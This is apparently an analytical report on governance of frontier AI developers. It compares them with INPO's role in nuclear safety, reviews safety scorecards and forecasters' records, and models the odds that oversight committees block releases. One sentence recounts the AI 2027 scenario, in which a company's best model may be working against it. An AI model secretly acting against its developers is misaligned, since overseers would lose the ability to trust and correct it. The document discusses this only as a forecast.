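The American nuclear industry is the best example of competitors improving one another's safety. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in March 1979, a presidential panel recommended an industry body, and plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010).

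The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams that include experienced staff from other operators to inspect each plant. A presentation published by the think tank CSIS describes how INPO works. The industry helps to write the standards, but INPO makes the final decisions. Its reports are confidential. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO takes the matter to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a change of executives or a shutdown. Some members resisted for the first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave INPO more authority.

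Operators accept this partly because they are liable for one another's accidents. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident exhausts a plant's own insurance, every reactor owner in the country must contribute through what the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, calls retrospective premiums. The limit was about $158 million per reactor in 2023, so a company with ten reactors could owe about $1.58 billion for an accident at another company's plant. INPO's ratings also affect what plants pay for their own insurance, which adds to the pressure. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured.

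Devanney gives most of the credit to INPO, but INPO has worked best with the regulator behind it. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board how badly the company had managed the plant, and the company's two top executives soon left. The directors could not easily dismiss a judgement from the company's peers, and the NRC's shutdown made it expensive to ignore.

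Unplanned reactor shutdowns across the country fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s. Regulation tightened over the same period, so INPO can't be credited with the whole decline. Both INPO and the NRC also missed serious corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

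AI developers share one of the nuclear operators' reasons to cooperate, since a catastrophe at one developer could bring severe restrictions on all. But most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate regions at regulated prices, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. Their reactors also changed slowly enough for inspectors to build expertise. AI developers compete for the same customers, and what an inspector learns about a model may be the very information a competitor wants.

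After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the presidential commission, suggested that the offshore oil industry create an equivalent of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in addition to strong federal regulation. The industry set up a safety centre in 2011, but placed it inside its own lobbying association and had no system of shared liability like the one for nuclear reactors.

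Congress could create that liability for AI. If five developers had to split equally the first $10 billion of damage from a catastrophe at any of them, each would owe $2 billion even when a competitor's carelessness was to blame. Each would then have a strong reason to want inspectors in its competitors' offices. A developer that thought its models were much safer than the others' would object to paying for the others' accidents. Nuclear operators could have made the same objection, but they could not leave the scheme without giving up their reactors.

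## From track record to forecast

Most of the evidence about internal governance comes from individual episodes, such as a chief executive's dismissal, a policy rewrite or a break-in. Researchers have also scored developers' conduct systematically, and forecasters have published predictions about the industry with dates attached. This material supports a few modest forecasts, but not a reliable estimate of how likely an oversight body is to stop a release.

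### What the scorecards measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas.

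The table shows overall scores out of 4.3, with the governance and accountability grade in brackets. The older figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C+) | 2.64 (A−) | 2.67 (B−) | 2.66 (B) |
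| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C−) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (D) | 2.08 (C−) | 2.01 (C−) |
| Meta | 0.65 (D−) | 1.06 (D−) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 0.75 (F) | 1.23 (C−) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |

Anthropic has ranked first in every edition, and the top three companies have always been the same. Changes in grades between editions are harder to trust. Anthropic's governance grade fell by a full letter in the second half of 2025, but no known change to its board or the Trust during that time would justify the drop. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C in 2026 because its score dropped by 0.03, and the text beside the scorecard still lists it as a C+.

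The governance grade is also a poor guide to who can stop a release, because three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing and only one covers whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. A developer could therefore raise its grade with a better whistleblowing policy without giving anyone new power over releases. The reviewers' recommendations are more useful. The reviewers want OpenAI's leaders to lose the power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executives.

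An average grade can obscure the most important event of the period. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and one reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's safety framework grade rose from C+ to B− in that edition. The panel credited Anthropic for promising more reporting and outside review in its new policy. Someone who followed only the grades would have concluded that Anthropic's commitments were getting stronger.

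Limited disclosure also makes the scores harder to interpret. xAI had answered the two previous surveys but not this one, so its lower score may partly reflect less disclosure. The reviewers disagreed about how to treat companies that publish little. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others gave these companies credit because nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also campaigns on AI risk and chose the panel, which may make the grades harsher but would not obviously favour one company over another.

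### Did companies keep their promises to governments?

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, and nine more joined within a year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores these companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments. A yes had to be supported by company documents dated no later than the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently, agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Meta 67%. xAI had never signed the commitments.

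The question closest to internal governance was whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams. To pass, a company had to name such a team and document that it had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and the start-up Inflection did. OpenAI failed this question in a year when it dissolved its Superalignment team and dispersed its AGI Readiness team. It still came first overall because the question counted for one point in 30. Inflection's pass also means little, since Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

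A failure in this study may also mean only that a company published nothing. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, and some secrecy about those protections is sensible. Conversely, several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they produced neither.

The promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies agreed not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Ten of the 16 appear in an early 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks. Several of them, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, published within about a week of the deadline,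 and xAI's framework was only a draft. The Midas Project concluded that most of the 16 had not fulfilled every part of the promise, according to its press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

The safety frameworks that AI developers have published score low against risk management standards from other industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover only what companies promised in writing, not whether they kept those promises.

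A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% for governance, where the median was 20%. Most developers could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Most also scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

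These results support one fairly confident forecast, that developers will usually publish a document they have promised by a certain date, especially if anyone can check whether it exists. OpenAI's report on its mission, which appears to be missing, is an exception. Developers have a much worse record on promises to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned theirs.

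Anthropic leads in both the index and the study of frameworks, but this is weaker evidence than two independent results would be. The institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their research, to prepare its section on safety frameworks.

### What forecasters have predicted

Informed people are often wrong about AI even when they choose what to predict. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025. It counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partly correct predictions get half credit.

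Forecasts about who controls an AI company are rarer than forecasts about the technology. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey on the pace of AI progress, and the AI Futures Project described the 2026 survey as covering benchmark scores, revenues, AI's effect on productivity, and public opinion. Outsiders can look up numerical answers to such questions, but rarely to questions about a board's authority.

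The best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, includes governance. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published it in April 2025. In it, a whistleblower at the leading American developer reveals in October 2027 that the company's best model may be working against it. A committee of executives and government officials then decides whether to slow down, with a different ending for each choice. *AI 2027* gives no probability for either decision, so events could make one ending look more realistic but could not show that the writers were overconfident about it.

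The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Weighting every prediction equally gives an average of 75%, but the project considers this a worse indicator. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid automation of AI research that it places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The grading covers technical progress, so it is little evidence of whether the forecasters understand boards and committees.

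Two of the scenario's predictions about governments can now be checked. In the scenario, the Pentagon starts contracting directly with the leading developer in late 2026, but Anthropic won its Pentagon contract in July 2025. The scenario also has China bringing its main AI companies together in a state-led effort in mid-2026. There is no public sign of this as of early December, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai still operate as separate companies. Two predictions are too few to judge how accurate the scenario's forecasting is.

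Another forecast of government direction has not yet reached its deadline. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would run some form of project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also wanted the laboratories to guard their secrets far more closely. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* argues that advanced AI spread widely instead, which weakens the case for a single government project.

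FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expected slower progress than *AI 2027* did, partly because of commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later it found many of the scenario's predictions "scarily close" to reality. Governments did intervene. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, then released it to the public on 9 July. The restriction lasted only 13 days, so a forecaster can be right that governments will intervene and still overestimate how much they will slow the industry down.

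Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, suit questions with quick, public answers. In November 2023, for example, people could bet on whether Sam Altman would return to OpenAI. A market on whether a safety committee will block a release next year would be harder to interpret. If the true chance of a block were 20% and half of blocks stayed secret, traders should price the bet at about 10%, because it would pay nothing if the block stayed secret.

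A useful governance question therefore has a date and an answer that outsiders can check. For example, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Whether they do so will show how they respond to a government deadline, but not how much influence the auditors have.

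### Twenty reviews without a block

Suppose, as an illustration, that an oversight body has reviewed 20 proposed releases and blocked none. A simple calculation of how likely it is to block the next one shows how little we can conclude from that record.

The answer depends on the prior, which is what the forecaster believed before seeing the record. A uniform prior treats every possible rate of blocking, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. Using this prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary block and one imaginary approval to the record. That makes one block in 22 reviews, so the forecaster would put the chance of a block next time at about 4.5%.

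The chance that the next review ends in approval is 21/22. If it does, the record is one review longer and the chance for the following review rises to 22/23, and so on up to 30/31 for the tenth. Multiplying these ten fractions gives 21/31, so the chance that all ten reviews end in approval is about 68%, and the chance of at least one block is about 32%.

Statisticians often use another prior, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. It amounts to adding half a block and half an approval to the record, and it lowers the estimate to about 18%. The table also includes a sceptic who starts with one imaginary block and 99 imaginary approvals, and a forecaster who counts delays as blocks.

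| Assumption | Chance of a block at the next review | Chance of at least one in the next ten |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 4.5% | 32% |
| Jeffreys prior | 2.4% | 18% |
| Sceptic's prior | 0.8% | 8% |
| Uniform prior, with two of the 20 reviews counted as blocks because they caused delays | 14% | 70% |

The first three forecasters have seen the same record, but their estimates for the next ten reviews range from 8% to 32%. The record contains no blocks, so these estimates depend heavily on the imaginary blocks in the forecasters' priors. A figure like 32% therefore mostly reflects the forecaster's prior rather than the record.

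The definition of a block matters even more. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has formally requested two delays, so forecasts about delays can draw on real events. The record is therefore a much better guide to whether a committee will ask for extra time than to whether it will ever refuse permanently.

The figure of 20 has to include every model that management submitted for review, because a blocked model is never released. A count of only the released models would show no blocks even if the committee had stopped half of those submitted.

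### Comparing binding and advisory oversight

A forecaster can also ask which of two futures fits the evidence better. Suppose someone considers binding oversight at a company a third as likely as advisory oversight. The odds are then 1 to 3, so binding oversight has a 25% probability if these are the only two possibilities.

The company then appoints a qualified critic to its safety committee. The forecaster thinks this had a 60% chance of happening under binding oversight and a 30% chance under advisory oversight. It was twice as likely under binding oversight, so the odds of binding oversight double to 2 to 3, and its probability rises to 40% (2 ÷ 5).

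Ten months later the committee still has no staff. The forecaster estimates that the chance of this was 40% under binding oversight and 80% under advisory oversight. The odds of binding oversight therefore halve, from 2 to 3 to 1 to 3, and its probability returns to its starting value of 25%.

Most of the evidence in the public record is about this strong or weaker. Anthropic's pause of November 2026 might be only 1.1 times as likely under binding oversight, since a cautious chief executive could have ordered it alone. That would raise the probability from 25% to about 27%. A documented refusal over management's objections might be 20 times as likely under binding oversight, and would alone raise the probability from 25% to 87% (20 ÷ 23). It would take five separate pieces of evidence, each twice as likely under binding oversight, to pass 90%.

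Pieces of evidence would have to be independent to be counted separately. If two newspapers report the same appointment from the same source, a forecaster might double the odds twice and reach 4 to 3, or 57%, when the evidence justifies doubling them only once, to 2 to 3, or 40%.

The starting odds are also a judgement. The record of similar bodies in other industries could justify a low figure, because owners and managers have often got their way, but none of those bodies oversaw a frontier developer. The calculation also leaves out founder control, outside rules and state direction. If binding and advisory oversight together had only a 50% chance, a 40% share of that would be 20% overall.

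### Why the record is weaker than it looks

There are only five main American developers, and their structures differ so much that Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit are each the only example of their kind. If either works well, it will be hard to tell whether the structure or the people in it deserve the credit. Even five identical trusts without a failure would leave a lot of doubt, because if each had a 45% chance of failing, all five would still succeed about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

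The events aren't independent either. Four companies weakened their pledges to pause, but they were watching one another and competing for the same customers, so their decisions may be closer to one event than to four. The same applies to reviews inside one company, where the same people use the same procedure each time. If 20 reviews contained only five separate decisions, the uniform prior would give a 1 in 7 chance of a block at the next such decision, rather than 1 in 22.

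Comparisons between companies are also skewed because the Musk trial exposed much more about OpenAI than about its competitors. If OpenAI and a competitor each had four serious disputes over a release, and the public learned of three at OpenAI and one at the competitor, OpenAI would seem to have had three times as many. Collecting more newspaper articles won't correct this, because reporters will keep finding more about companies with more court documents and more former employees willing to talk.

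Older cases are also weaker evidence because the rules have changed so often. OpenAI's committee gained its explicit power to halt a release in October 2025, so the skipped review of GPT-4 in 2022 happened under different rules. Anthropic has rewritten its policy and listed its shares within the past year. Three federal bills would let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues, and one of them, the MONITOR Act, would require official approval before a release. Under such a law, a company's own committee might block releases more often because it had legal support, or less often because it expected the regulator to block them.

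Deterrence is the hardest problem, because if managers anticipate a committee's objections, it may never have to block anything. We can estimate the effect by combining the two calculations. Suppose a powerless committee never blocks anything, while a strong one has a 5% chance of blocking each model it reviews. The strong committee would get through 20 reviews without a block only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so a clean record would lower the probability of binding oversight from 25% to about 11%. But if managers anticipate most objections and the chance of a block is only 1%, even a strong committee has an 82% chance of a clean record, and such a record lowers the probability of binding oversight only to about 21%.

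Public data cannot show which of these figures is more accurate. No frontier developer is known to publish a list of the models that managers changed, postponed or withdrew because they expected an objection, though such a list would help a great deal.
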